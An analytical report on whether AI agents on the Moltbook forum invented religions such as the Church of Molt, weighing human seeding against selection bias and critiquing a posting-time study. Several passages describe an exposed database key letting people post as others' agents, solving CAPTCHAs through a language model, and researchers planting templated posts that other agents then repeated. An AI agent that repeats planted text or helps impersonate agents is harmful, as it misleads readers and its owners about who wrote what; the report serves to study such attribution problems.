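# Human Seeding and Selection Bias in Which AI Religions Get Noticed

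## Why do people think AIs keep inventing religions?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by continuing the text they are given. Since 2024, several of them, running with little supervision, have produced scriptures, prophets and long passages about cosmic unity, and bloggers and reporters have treated these episodes as a pattern. The blogger Scott Alexander made the boldest version of this claim on 2 February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*: "Wherever there are AIs unyoked from human tasks, they start founding new religions."

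On 28 January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents. According to its homepage, people were welcome to observe, but only agents could post. The next day, an agent there announced the Church of Molt, or Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed faith, and within about a week the story had reached the general press. A fairly sober Associated Press explainer by Huamani (2026), *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, ran in Fortune under a headline about agents that "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans".

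### How the agents and the forum work

An agent is a language model run by software that lets it act repeatedly, without a person typing each step. A chatbot answers when someone writes to it; an agent can carry on to the next step of a job, and NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026) gives organizing an inbox and booking travel as typical jobs. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the owner's own computer and can reach the owner's files and messaging apps. (The owner is the person who sets up an agent, pays for it and can instruct it at any time.)

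The lobsters came from OpenClaw's branding. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* recounts that the program was called Clawdbot for most of January 2026, then Moltbot after a trademark dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and finally OpenClaw. Claws and molting were therefore part of the agents' surroundings before any agent preached about them.

An OpenClaw agent starts each session with no memory of the last one except a folder of text files. One of these, SOUL.md, holds its personality. The agent reads it at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group that runs several such agents. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends filling the file with tone, opinions, humor and boundaries, but an owner can write anything there. The agent can edit it too, and OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* asks it to tell the user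 when it does. The template opens with the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It later explains that the agent wakes up fresh each session and persists through its files. The template doesn't describe a religion, but an agent that reads it each session has some religious vocabulary, such as soul, waking and persistence, before it reaches the forum.

The heartbeat was a timer that, in early 2026, ran an agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. On each run, the agent read a short checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md and stopped if nothing on it needed attention, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page. OpenClaw has since replaced the timer with ordinary scheduled jobs, as its *Heartbeat migration* page describes, but the Church of Molt began while the heartbeat was still in use.

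Two days after Moltbook launched, Willison (2026) described how agents join the site in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The owner sends the agent a link to SKILL.md, Moltbook's instruction file. The agent follows it to register through the site's programming interface, which accepts commands from software, and receives a secret key and a claim link. The owner then posts a tweet to confirm ownership, and the account goes live. Following SKILL.md, the agent also adds a line to its heartbeat checklist to fetch and follow Moltbook's current instructions if at least four hours have passed since its last visit. From then on, the agent can read, vote, comment, post and open new boards, called "submolts", without a person operating it.

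But the owner can step in at any time. A section of Moltbook's SKILL.md titled "Your Human Can Ask Anytime" lists sample orders that the agent should obey without waiting for the heartbeat. Posts ordered by an owner and posts triggered by the timer arrive through the same interface and look the same to readers. The file's closing ideas for newcomers, such as sharing discoveries, welcoming other agents and starting discussions about AI, don't mention religion.

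The site's own count of agents is a poor guide to how many separate writers the forum had. When Willison captured the homepage on 30 January, it showed 32,912 agents but only 3,130 posts. By 5 February the count had passed 1.6 million, while researchers at the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in the site's database. One of the researchers told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts.

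### The Church of Molt

The church's founding agent, Memeothy, took the title of First Prophet. The first 64 agents to join became its 64 Prophets and could add verses to its scripture, which Astral Codex Ten called "vague religion-themed AI slop". New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* instead credits an agent named RenBot, "The Shellbreaker", with starting the faith and introducing its five tenets, three shells, three rituals, 32 verses and an oath. Perhaps RenBot wrote a scripture for a church that Memeothy had already founded. The owner of the agent behind the church has said that it all happened overnight, while they slept.

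The teaching makes more sense if you know that a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software compresses or drops the older part. New Humanist retells RenBot's origin story, in which the agent once lived in "one brittle shell", the context window. The shell cracked and the agent's identity scattered. Then a being named the Claw reached up from the abyss and taught molting, which means shedding what is stale and keeping what is true. In practice, the agent should write down important things before the window fills up. RenBot called the religion "a practical myth".

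The tenets follow the same line, though the list has not stayed fixed. Early versions included the sayings that memory is sacred, that the shell is mutable and that context is consciousness. A later list, on ClawHub's *Crustafarianism* page, keeps the first of these and runs: Memory is Sacred, Question Your Purpose, Serve Without Subservience, Build Meaningful Artifacts, The Molt is Coming. (ClawHub is a public directory of add-ons for OpenClaw.)

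The church's website had artwork and a membership count, which New Humanist reported as 1,061; the later ClawHub page lists "850+". The church also had an add-on for recruits. According to ClawHub's *Church of Molt* page, an agent joins by running a short script that registers it and submits its first verse to the "Great Book". All 64 Prophet seats are full, so newcomers enter as "Devout Crustafarians".

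### The other cases in the pattern

People who think that AIs keep inventing religions usually have four more cases in mind.

- Emergence was a rival faith on Moltbook, whose founder, an agent named TokhyAgent, left invitations to join under hundreds of other agents' posts.
- Spiralism is a loose body of writing about spirals, recursion and awakening, which ChatGPT users and the personas they had "awakened" spread across Reddit from about April 2025, as Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, documented.
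- Truth Terminal is a chatbot by Andy Ayrey, with roots in an experiment whose chatbots produced the "Gnosis of Goatse", a mock scripture that treats a notorious obscene image as a divine revelation.
- Claude's self-conversations are experiments at Anthropic in which two copies of the model talk to each other, and which often drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss attractor state".

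Any count of AI religions needs to distinguish religion-making from spiritual language. In this report, religion-making means producing a named faith with doctrine, texts or roles, and an invitation to join. Spiritual language is talk of transcendence, unity or the sacred without a named faith, doctrine or membership. A model can produce a lot of spiritual language without making a religion.

Neither definition depends on whether an agent believes anything. New Humanist borrows a distinction from the psychology of religion between extrinsic religiosity, such as attending services for the company, and intrinsic religiosity, a felt communion with something larger. It places Crustafarianism closer to the extrinsic kind, since intrinsic religiosity would require an inner life. Alexander instead suggests testing whether a religion changes behavior, for example whether a Moltbook religion that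 forbade agents to use their tools on the Sabbath would hold up their owners' work one day a week. That would be a striking result, but a church can fail this test even if it has a name, a creed and a membership roll.

The Church of Molt almost certainly counts as religion-making by these definitions. Emergence has a name, a founder and a recruitment drive, though its doctrine looks thin. Claude's conversations with itself are the weakest example. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the result as sounding "a lot like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism", but the conversations led to no church or recruitment, and Anthropic found that Claude almost never mentioned supernatural beings.

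Spiralism is an intermediate case. Users and their chatbots set up websites and discussion groups to spread it, and Lopez called it "quasi-religious" but could not tell whether it was a shared ideology or only a set of similar themes. Lopez also had a hunch that Claude's spiritual bliss was the same phenomenon, and wanted to see the full transcripts. Yet that hunch is one of the main reasons people treat separate episodes as a single story.

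Truth Terminal has a scripture, but its religious output is hardly surprising given how Ayrey trained it. According to *Truth Terminal: A Reconstruction of Events*, he trained an existing model further on about 500 strange chatbot conversations and a paper on AI-generated religions that he had written with Claude's help.

So only two of the five are clear cases of religion-making. Both appeared on the same forum within the same few days, among agents that could read each other's posts. Memeothy even proposed to the Emergentists that the two faiths might be aspects of one philosophy.

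### From a model to a newspaper reader

Almost nobody who has heard of the Church of Molt read about it on Moltbook. An agent's writing passes through several stages before it reaches a newspaper reader, and people make choices at most of them. An owner sets up an agent and decides what goes into its files. The agent writes a post, and someone browsing thousands of posts notices it. Others repost it, usually as a screenshot. Then a reporter decides to cover it, and an editor gives the story a headline.

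The Church of Molt went from announcement to Associated Press explainer in about a week. Memeothy announced it on 29 January, Alexander published a first collection of favorite posts on 30 January, and the explainer came out on 6 February. *Chatbots created their own faith*, a religion column, added another step by taking its account of the tenets from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, so its readers got one language model's summary of what other language models had posted.

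Three explanations compete for the apparent pattern, and each puts the weight on a different part of that chain.

One reason is seeding, which is any human act that puts a religious theme into an agent's output, from a hint in SOUL.md to text that the agent posts word for word. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expected Moltbook to have everything from owners who say "Post about whatever you want" to owners who supply the finished post, and he warned that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human. He did not think that people could have typed everything, because the comments came too fast. He had also sent his own copy of Claude to the forum, where its comments resembled the others. That is fair evidence that models can write typical Moltbook comments without a script, but much weaker evidence about who was behind a church with a website. Even in the post that makes the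 sweeping claim about AIs founding religions, Alexander suspected human intervention in the two faiths that lasted.

Another explanation is that people picked out the religious posts. Agents write about many things, and a post about a lobster god spreads further than one about phone settings. On 30 January, the most-upvoted post in Moltbook's short history was an account of a routine coding task, but it made no headlines. Judging all of the agents' writing by posts chosen for being striking is selection bias, and it could make a rare kind of output look common even if no owner ever mentioned God.

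The remaining explanation is that models tend to produce this material by themselves. People usually attribute this to training data. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told NPR that these systems have learned from Reddit and from science fiction, "so they know how to act like a crazy AI on Reddit". A forum that looks like Reddit, with lobsters on the page and talk of souls in the settings, may be enough to prompt them. Claude's self-conversations are better evidence of the tendency because they had no forum or audience, but they show a pull toward spiritual language, which is still a step short of inventing tenets and 64 seats.

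All three explanations can be partly true at once, and in Truth Terminal's case they plainly were. Chatbots wrote the "Gnosis of Goatse" in open-ended conversation, with help from what the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) calls "Ayrey's goading". According to the published reconstruction, the conversations used to train Truth Terminal were some of the most bizarre in the collection.

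## How can a person put religion into what an agent posts?

Ayrey chose the text that Truth Terminal was trained on, so he could shape the model itself. Moltbook owners mostly ran agents on models that other companies had trained, but they still had many ways to bring religion into a post. These range from methods so weak that an owner may not notice using them to methods in which the agent contributes nothing.

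### The job, the personality file and the reading list

An ordinary task can bring religion into an agent's posts. Ainun Najib's agent, AI-Noon, reminded his family to pray five times a day and made math animations in Indonesian. On Moltbook it posted like a Muslim jurist. When an agent named Pith described moving from one underlying model to another, AI-Noon replied with an Islamic perspective. Another agent believed it had a sister, and AI-Noon told it that this probably counted as real kinship under Islamic law. Alexander, who collected these comments in Astral Codex Ten, thought calling the agent Muslim would be an exaggeration, but suggested that the prayer schedule had put it into "an Islamic frame of mind", at least until its context changed.

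The agent's public profile mentions the prayer reminders, so an outside reader can see a likely source of its religious posts. But the reader can't tell whether that job was the only cause, because Najib may also have written something about Islam in the agent's settings. The case also does little to explain the Church of Molt, since a prayer schedule leads to posts about a religion that already exists. The nearest equivalent for the church would be an agent that manages memory files under a lobster logo, as nearly every OpenClaw agent does.

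An owner can seed religion more directly by editing SOUL.md, a file on the owner's computer that includes the agent's interests. Adding "prophecy" to those interests seeds every later session. Forum readers never see the file, so if an agent posts about scripture every day, they can't tell whether the owner asked for that or the agent edited the file itself.

An account's name sometimes hints at what its owner wanted. In *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, the researcher Riegler discusses two manipulative accounts called "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan". He rejects the idea that the agents came up with this behaviour themselves: "They were instructed to have this behaviour." Yet the same article presents Crustafarianism as a religion that the agents established. Both descriptions may be right, but readers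 can't see an agent's SOUL.md, whether it asks for a prophet or a troublemaker.

Owners also give their agents things to read. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Moltbook owners in July and August and found a well-documented case of religious seeding. An artist in his forties, whom they call User C, had given his agent theology, sects, an invented pseudo-religion and slug biology. He ran the agent as an art experiment that grew from a small set of starting ideas. He said that if its output became generic, he would probably change something "in the seed rather than in single posts".

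The results still surprised User C. The agent developed what he called an "internal logic", and themes appeared that he had "never explicitly told it". He could honestly say that he hadn't written his agent's theology, even though he had put religion into the agent by hand. An owner's surprise is therefore poor evidence that a religion came from the model.

Of the 53 other owners Lai and colleagues surveyed, 53% had supplied material of their own, 45% had given the agent a persona, and 72% had done at least one of the two. All but three had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least once a week. The researchers only approached owners whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts, so owners of ordinary agents may well do less, though the Church of Molt's founder was not an ordinary agent.

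The platform can also seed posts through SKILL.md. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) quotes three of its suggestions: a post about a job the agent has just done for its owner, a request for help when it is stuck, and a thread on "AI/agent life". None is religious, though the last is close to the church's favorite subjects of memory and identity. Li searched 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks for matching phrases and found them in about 2.5%, with agent life accounting for 1.4%. The real influence is probably larger, because a phrase search misses any agent that follows a suggestion in its own words. Still, SKILL.md is unusual because outsiders can read the same text as the agents, if they have the version from the right day.

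Several new boards were appearing every minute, and Alexander wondered whether the site's owner was seeding the platform more heavily by having an AI generate funny ones. He rejected the idea because the boards' welcome posts seemed to come from many different ordinary accounts. That argument now looks weak, since one person could easily create any number of accounts.

### Orders and finished text

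An owner can also ask the agent to post about religion, with a prompt as short as "Post something about God." The model writes the post, but a human chose the theme, and the text may look no different from a post that nobody requested. The timing might differ, because an order to post immediately can break the regular rhythm of the agent's heartbeat. Li built a test on that idea.

Sometimes the owner first picks up the religious theme from the forum. The Church of Molt urged its recruits to carry the message to their owners' social networks. *Mind Viruses* (2026) notes that the church might have spread partly through a person who became interested in the website. That person could add an apparent convert to the forum just by running the church's install command or telling an agent to run it.

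An owner can go further and supply the whole post, so that the agent only delivers it. Human-written posts were common enough that one agent complained about them. Alexander called the problem "humanslop" and suggested checking posts with Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. That might catch an owner who types out a scripture by hand, but it would miss one who asks a chatbot for 32 verses about a lobster and pastes them in, because an AI did write the text, even though it wasn't the agent named on the post.

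A person can also post without an agent. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found that a person could publish an "agent" post with a basic web request, and that the platform had no way to check whether an AI had sent it. By June, Moltbook required agents to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle normally used to tell people from programs, before posting. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that a person can solve it by hand or pass it to a language model, and then keep posting through the site's programming interface.

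Agents can also repeat text that a person planted, even if their owners had no part in it. The Decoder reports on researchers who set up several accounts, generated posts from templates and coordinated upvotes for them. Other agents soon repeated variations of the posts. The posts that drew the most interaction ended with open questions and used terms already in the agents' instructions, such as "heartbeat behavior" and "skills". The researchers weren't promoting a religion, but a religious theme could presumably spread the same way. A person would have started it, but an agent that repeated it might have nothing religious in its SOUL.md and an owner who never asked for religious posts.

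### Posting as someone else's agent

For at least a few days, a person could also post under the name of someone else's agent. Researchers at Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sends to every browser. Such a key is normally harmless because separate rules limit what it can open, but Moltbook had left those rules out. The key opened the entire database, including access tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents.

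Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. The researchers also found that they could edit existing posts, and confirmed this by replacing the title and text of a live post with a test message. They first contacted Moltbook late on 31 January, and the last security hole was closed by 01:00 UTC on 1 February.

A hijacked post appears on the victim's profile like any other. The agent's real owner might notice it, and the site's server logs might show an unfamiliar sender, but readers have no way to tell who wrote it. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, said in the explainer that ran in Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls the result "attribution fog".

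The Church of Molt opened on 29 January, two days before the repairs, so a stranger could in principle have written its founding post or altered it afterwards. There is no sign that anyone did, and hijacking seems an unlikely explanation because an owner has said the agent was theirs.

The same database showed about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents per person. Wiz concluded that the "revolutionary AI social network was largely humans operating fleets of bots". The average is a bit misleading because a few owners with a simple registration script could account for most of the total. Most registered agents also seem to have been silent, since Li found only 55,932 that had written anything in the two weeks of posts and comments collected for the study. People who own many bots also don't necessarily dictate what they post.

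Researchers can't infer how many people are behind an AI religion from how many agents belong to it. The church's 64 Prophets could have had 64 owners or one. Moltbook shows the X handle of the person who claimed each agent, which according to Lai and colleagues is the only public link between an agent and a person. But that link is weak. Li found that 31% of 18,651 owner accounts had no followers, which suggests that people created many of them just for Moltbook.

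The Network Contagion Research Institute, a group that studies how manipulation spreads online, examined about 47,000 posts from the forum's first three days. Li quotes the institute as judging it "fundamentally ambiguous" whether humans or AI had written the content. It thought that people could influence posts through several channels and that the platform's design could not prevent this.

Li objects that the institute treated a hard problem as unsolvable, and argues that statistical methods can separate the two kinds of activity. That may be true for the forum as a whole, but the institute's judgment has held up well for individual posts. Lai and colleagues had 13.5 million posts and comments covering nearly five months, and they still list direct human authorship as an unmeasured possibility because Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post. *Agents in the Wild*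 (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which studied nine days of the forum, reported that agents "spontaneously" developed organized religion within three to five days. "Spontaneously" seems too strong, because the posts are only evidence of how fast religion appeared.

### What happened while rk slept

The best-known evidence against seeding comes from a user called rk, who owns the agent behind the Church of Molt. According to rk, the agent designed the faith "while I slept". On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports a narrower claim, that the agent started the religion's board during the night. He had been wondering whether real individual AIs were creating the boards, and reasoned that they must be if rk was telling the truth.

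If rk was telling the truth, then rk didn't write the scripture overnight and the agent did a good deal of work unattended. That would be a real finding about what agents can do. But the claim covers only the hours when rk was asleep, not what SOUL.md contained, what rk had given the agent to read, or what rk had asked for the evening before. User C never told his agent what to conclude either, but its source material contained a pseudo-religion.

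The claim also does not explain the website. Somebody had to register the church's domain and pay for it. An agent might have done this, since The Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform* mentions that some agents can use credit cards, but an owner would first have had to give it a means of payment.

Li dates the founding post to 20:40 UTC on 29 January, which was 3:40 p.m. in New York and 5:40 a.m. the next day in Tokyo. That timing easily fits the account if rk lives in East Asia. If rk lives in the United States, the agent may have designed the church the night before, but it announced the church in the middle of the day, when rk could have been at the keyboard. The post also advertised 63 of 64 Prophet seats as still open, so the church's structure was in place before the announcement.

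Li thinks the post's wording suggests that a person wrote it, because its absurd humor, exact numbers and quasi-religious language have "the hallmarks of human creative composition". This argument is weak because chatbots had already written the "Gnosis of Goatse", which is at least as absurd, and language models can easily produce exact numbers. The irregular posting times that Li found for the founding account are better evidence, but they describe the account's habits and can't show what rk typed on a given evening.

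A handful of records could settle the matter:

- SOUL.md and the agent's other files as they stood before the founding post, with their edit history.
- All messages between rk and the agent up to that point, above all the last ones before rk went to bed.
- The agent's run log, to see whether the heartbeat or a message from rk triggered the session that produced the church.
- The registration and payment records for the domain.
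- Moltbook's server logs for the founding post, because other people could have obtained the agent's token.

The messages sent to the agent matter most. If they contain only chores, the files don't mention religion, and a heartbeat run then proposes a church, the Church of Molt would be an excellent example of a model inventing a religion. If the last message was "start a religion and surprise me", rk's sentence would still be true, but the example would be much weaker. Li had no such records for any agent, and acknowledges that the study had no posts whose human or machine origin was already known. As things stand, rk's account is decent evidence that the agent wrote the theology, but poor evidence that it came up with the idea of having one.

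### Two religions from 2024 with known seeds

Much of this information is public for Truth Terminal. Ayrey had put religion into its training data, so it could later preach without a prompt about God. He also controlled what the bot posted. Because he could hold back a dull post and let a strange one through, he was choosing what the public saw as well as seeding the religion.

Retellings still tend to credit the bot. The BBC ran a headline about an AI that "became a crypto millionaire" and mentioned Ayrey's goading only in the article itself. The Korea Daily likewise reports that Truth Terminal "generated a separate religion", but it immediately adds that this came from a human-designed social experiment. It is less careful with the Church of Molt. It reports that people could not post on Moltbook, which Wiz had shown to be false, and that agents "left without external intervention" quickly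 formed belief systems. Further down, it relays a warning that skilled developers might be impersonating agents or secretly directing them, which would mean the agents had not been left alone.

In Project Sid, the company Altera placed large groups of agents in the video game Minecraft and watched how they organized themselves. The experimenters told some of the agents to be priests of Pastafarianism, an existing parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The priests preached to other agents, and talk of the religion spread. Short accounts that say Minecraft agents spread a religion by themselves are accurate about the spreading but leave out that the experimenters appointed the priests. Project Sid is evidence that agents will pass along a religion someone has supplied, which is much easier than founding one.

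## Do posting times show that people were behind the religious posts?

The messages between rk and the church's founding agent are private, but Moltbook shows when every post appeared. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li used those times to infer which agents had a person prompting them, and concluded that the forum's viral stories, including those about religion, were "overwhelmingly human-driven". The posting times are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true.

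Li finished a first version of the study on 7 February 2026, using ten days of posts, and a second on 12 February, using fourteen days of posts and a stricter method. Several results changed in the second version.

### Measuring an agent's rhythm

The method relies on the heartbeat, which sent agents to the forum about every four hours in Moltbook's first week. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals. Instructions from its owner, perhaps three in one evening and then none until the next day, make the gaps uneven.

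Li measures this with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Suppose an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours. The mean gap is 4.5 hours and every gap differs from it by half an hour, so the standard deviation is 0.5 hours and the CoV is 0.5 / 4.5, or 0.11.

A second agent also posts five times in 18 hours, but with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 14 hours. The mean gap is again 4.5 hours, and the gaps differ from it by 3.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 9.5 hours. The squares of those differences average 30.25, so the standard deviation is 5.5 and the CoV is 5.5 / 4.5, or 1.22. The second agent posts as often as the first, but much less regularly.

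Li classifies an agent as autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5, human-influenced if it is above 1.0, and unclear if it is in between. The second version uses only post times, because agents often comment in reaction to others, and it requires at least five posts per agent.

The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents. Only 9,838 agents had posted five times or more. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The median CoV was 1.08, barely within the human-influenced range, so a small measurement error could change the classification of many agents.

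The other 82% of agents posted too rarely to classify, and Li acknowledges that they may behave differently. An agent that joined the church, posted one verse and never posted again would be among them.

### Tracing six viral themes

Li then traced six themes that had made headlines. For each one, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest match and looked up the CoV of the agent that wrote it. Li also compared the theme's share of content before Moltbook went offline on 31 January with its share after the restart.

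The earliest match for the Church of Molt was its founding announcement, which came from an account that posted at irregular times. After the restart, the theme fell from 0.51% of content to 0.18%. Talk of consciousness, which Li traced to a post about error correction on 28 January, fell from 10.2% to 4.0%.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Share before | Share after | Fall | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
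| Hostility to humans | Unclear (CoV 0.88) | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.22-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classified | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Church of Molt | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.88-fold | Human-seeded |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.53-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
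| Secret languages | Not classified | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

The keywords for the church included "prophet" and "the claw". The first would match a post about Muhammad by an agent like AI-Noon, and the second might match a post about "the Clawdbot". So 0.51% is only a rough estimate of how much of the forum was about Crustafarianism.

The verdicts use a generous test for human seeding. A theme counts as human-seeded if its first author had a CoV above 1.0 or if its share fell by more than half after the restart. A theme that matches SKILL.md counts as suggested by the platform, whatever its timing, and the rest count as mixed. The rules include no verdict for themes that agents came up with by themselves.

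Li puts more weight on the finding that no theme started with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the six first authors could be classified, and autonomous agents are rare in this data. If you picked four classified agents at random, you would get no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51) and at least three human-influenced ones about 39% of the time. The agents that started the viral themes therefore look much like other agents on the forum.

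Li also notes that, on average, 91% of the material on these themes was in top-level posts and only 9% in replies. Li takes this as a sign that someone was broadcasting the themes rather than that they grew out of conversation. However, Li set out to collect every post but had only 11.6% of the comments, so replies were bound to look scarce. For consciousness, 88.3% of the 14,783 matches were posts. If the missing comments mentioned it as often as the collected ones did, that share would drop to about 47%. This estimate is rough because the collected comments weren't a random sample.

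### How an agent can look irregular without a person

The heartbeat wakes an agent regularly to read the forum, but the agent may then post, comment or do nothing. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and has the same chance, q, of posting each time. Over a long series, its CoV will then be the square root of 1 − q. If it posts on half its visits, its CoV is about 0.71, which Li counts as unclear. To get below 0.5, it has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts less often would miss that threshold even if its owner never contacted it.

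Posts missing from the data have the same effect as skipped visits. The dataset behind *Autoreflection* (2026) has 290,251 posts up to 8 February, about 63,000 more than Li had up to 10 February. Unless the larger set contains many duplicates, Li missed over a fifth of the posts, despite describing the collection as exhaustive. If an agent posted on 80% of its visits and the data included 80% of those posts, its CoV would be 0.6.

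Neither problem would normally push a long series above 1.0, but a change of schedule can. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the site changed its suggested interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days. An agent that posted on every visit, for two days on the old schedule and two days on the new one, would have twelve gaps of four hours and 96 of half an hour, which gives a CoV of about 1.24. Li would class this agent as human-influenced even though it was only following the platform's instructions.

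Zerhoudi and colleagues also come closest to replicating Li's timing test, but they interpret the result in the opposite way. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of a 40-day period, 99 had a CoV above 0.7, the study's cutoff for irregular timing. The researchers took this as a sign of automation because the agents acted in rapid bursts and then went quiet. The busiest agent made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand.

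This shows that a high CoV can come from a script, but it doesn't directly test Li's numbers. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and studied only the most active accounts, while Li left out comments and discarded gaps of less than a second.

In the data for the first version of Li's study, four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the total, and nearly all those with usable timestamps were posted on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. This is strong evidence of coordination, and someone presumably set up the scripts. But Li found the comments more varied than usual, which counts against a single operator. This is the study's most convincing use of timing, but it compares accounts with each other instead of using the CoV, and it concerns comment spam rather than religion.

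Posting times can also make a human-seeded agent look autonomous. If an owner writes "you are a prophet" in SOUL.md and then leaves the agent alone, it may post scripture every four hours and be classified as autonomous. Li mentions that owners might send prompts on a schedule to imitate a heartbeat, but an owner who put the religion in the settings wouldn't need to. At best, the CoV detects a person who interrupts an agent, so it can't detect an owner who seeded the religion beforehand.

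A different measure in *Autoreflection*, an agent's writing speed, has a similar limit. Writing speed is the number of characters in a post or comment divided by the time since the agent's previous one. A very high speed would rule out a person typing a scripture by hand, but not a person who had asked the agent for it in one line.

### Checking the labels against other evidence

With no posts of known origin to check the labels against, Li looked for indirect support.

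In the first version, Li found weak associations between how regularly agents posted and both their content and their owners' profiles, in the direction Li expected. The share of agents whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3% in the most regular group to 28.5% in the most irregular. The irregular agents also scored higher on a measure of promotional and forced-sounding content. Li argued that if the timing were just random variation, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles".

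In the second version, there was no significant relationship with either. Li now calls the signals independent and says each captures a different side of human influence. That is possible, since an owner could order philosophical posts or schedule adverts. But by the standard of the first version, the lack of a relationship is what we would expect if the timing labels were noise.

The content test had become cruder, which may explain part of the change. Li writes in the limitations section that no language-model analysis was available for the extended data, leaving only a search for telltale phrases. This is hard to reconcile with the methods section, where Li writes that a model had analyzed every post. Either way, a cruder test wouldn't explain why the link with the owners' accounts disappeared.

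Between the two versions, the autonomous share also fell from 26.5% to 15.3%, and the human-influenced share rose from 36.8% to 54.8%. Threads started by autonomous agents drew slightly more comments than those started by human-influenced ones in the first version, but far fewer in the second. Li attributes the change in labels to the longer period and to leaving out comments. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that many labels depended on choices about the method.

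Li says in an author's note that the whole study took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may still contain errors.

### The shutdown

Li relies mainly on the shutdown, since content and ownership provide no support. Moltbook went offline because the access keys had been exposed, and it reset them before reopening. According to Li, owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. That made the shutdown a natural experiment, an outside event that should affect agents differently depending on how much their owners were involved.

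Li reports that human-influenced agents came back first, making up 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours but only 36.9% of authors overall. The 36.9% figure seems to be left over from the paper's first version, where the human-influenced share was 36.8%. The correct overall share is now 54.8%, which is still well below 87.7%.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Li says that heartbeat agents came back first. The autonomous share of active authors rose from 9.2% between 30 January and 2 February to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. Li says this happened because heartbeat agents didn't need manual reconfiguration and resumed before their owners got involved. That explanation can't be right if the reset disabled every key, because heartbeat agents would then have needed manual reconfiguration too.

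The shutdown itself could have produced both results, because it put a long gap in the record of every agent that posted before and after it. If an agent had ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown, its mean gap would be 7.6 hours and the standard deviation 11.5 hours, so its CoV would be about 1.5. Li would call this agent human-influenced even if nobody had ever prompted it.

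A longer posting record doesn't reduce the effect of the 44-hour gap much. An agent that posted every four hours for all fourteen days, apart from that gap, would still have a CoV of about 1.02.

The only filter described in Li's methods section removes gaps shorter than a second, so the shutdown gap stays in. Agents that had posted before the shutdown and returned within six hours all have this gap in their records, so most of them would look irregular even if they were running on heartbeats. The same agents would look regular in a window that starts after the restart, because it doesn't contain the gap. Li would then find a human-influenced majority among the early returners and a jump in the autonomous share, even if there were no difference in how owners behaved.

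The size of this error depends on how many agents posted both before and after the shutdown, and many didn't. Of the 629 agents classed as autonomous in the first ten days, 474 posted nothing in the days that followed, while 37,130 agents posted for the first time after those ten days. Li has published the code and processed data, so the simplest check would be to remove the shutdown gap and classify the agents again.

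The shutdown's dates are also somewhat uncertain. Li dates it from about 17:35 UTC on 31 January to about 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours, not 44. A restart at the same time on 2 February would give 43 hours and 50 minutes, so the restart date is probably a day late. Li's count of 101 comments from the four spam accounts on 2 February is further evidence of a restart that day. If so, Li's "after the restart" period leaves out the first day after the restart.

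Other records suggest that the forum wasn't fully offline even until then:

- *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) reports 38,166 posts in an independent archive between 10:37 UTC on 31 January and 04:20 on 2 February. Some came before Li's shutdown began. But at the rate of about 43,000 posts a day that Li gives for 31 January, those seven hours would account for only about 12,500.
- The same archive has no comments for that period, which might look like a shutdown. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which describes how the archive works, says that its collector only began fetching comments on 2 February, so the hole may just reflect the collector's schedule.
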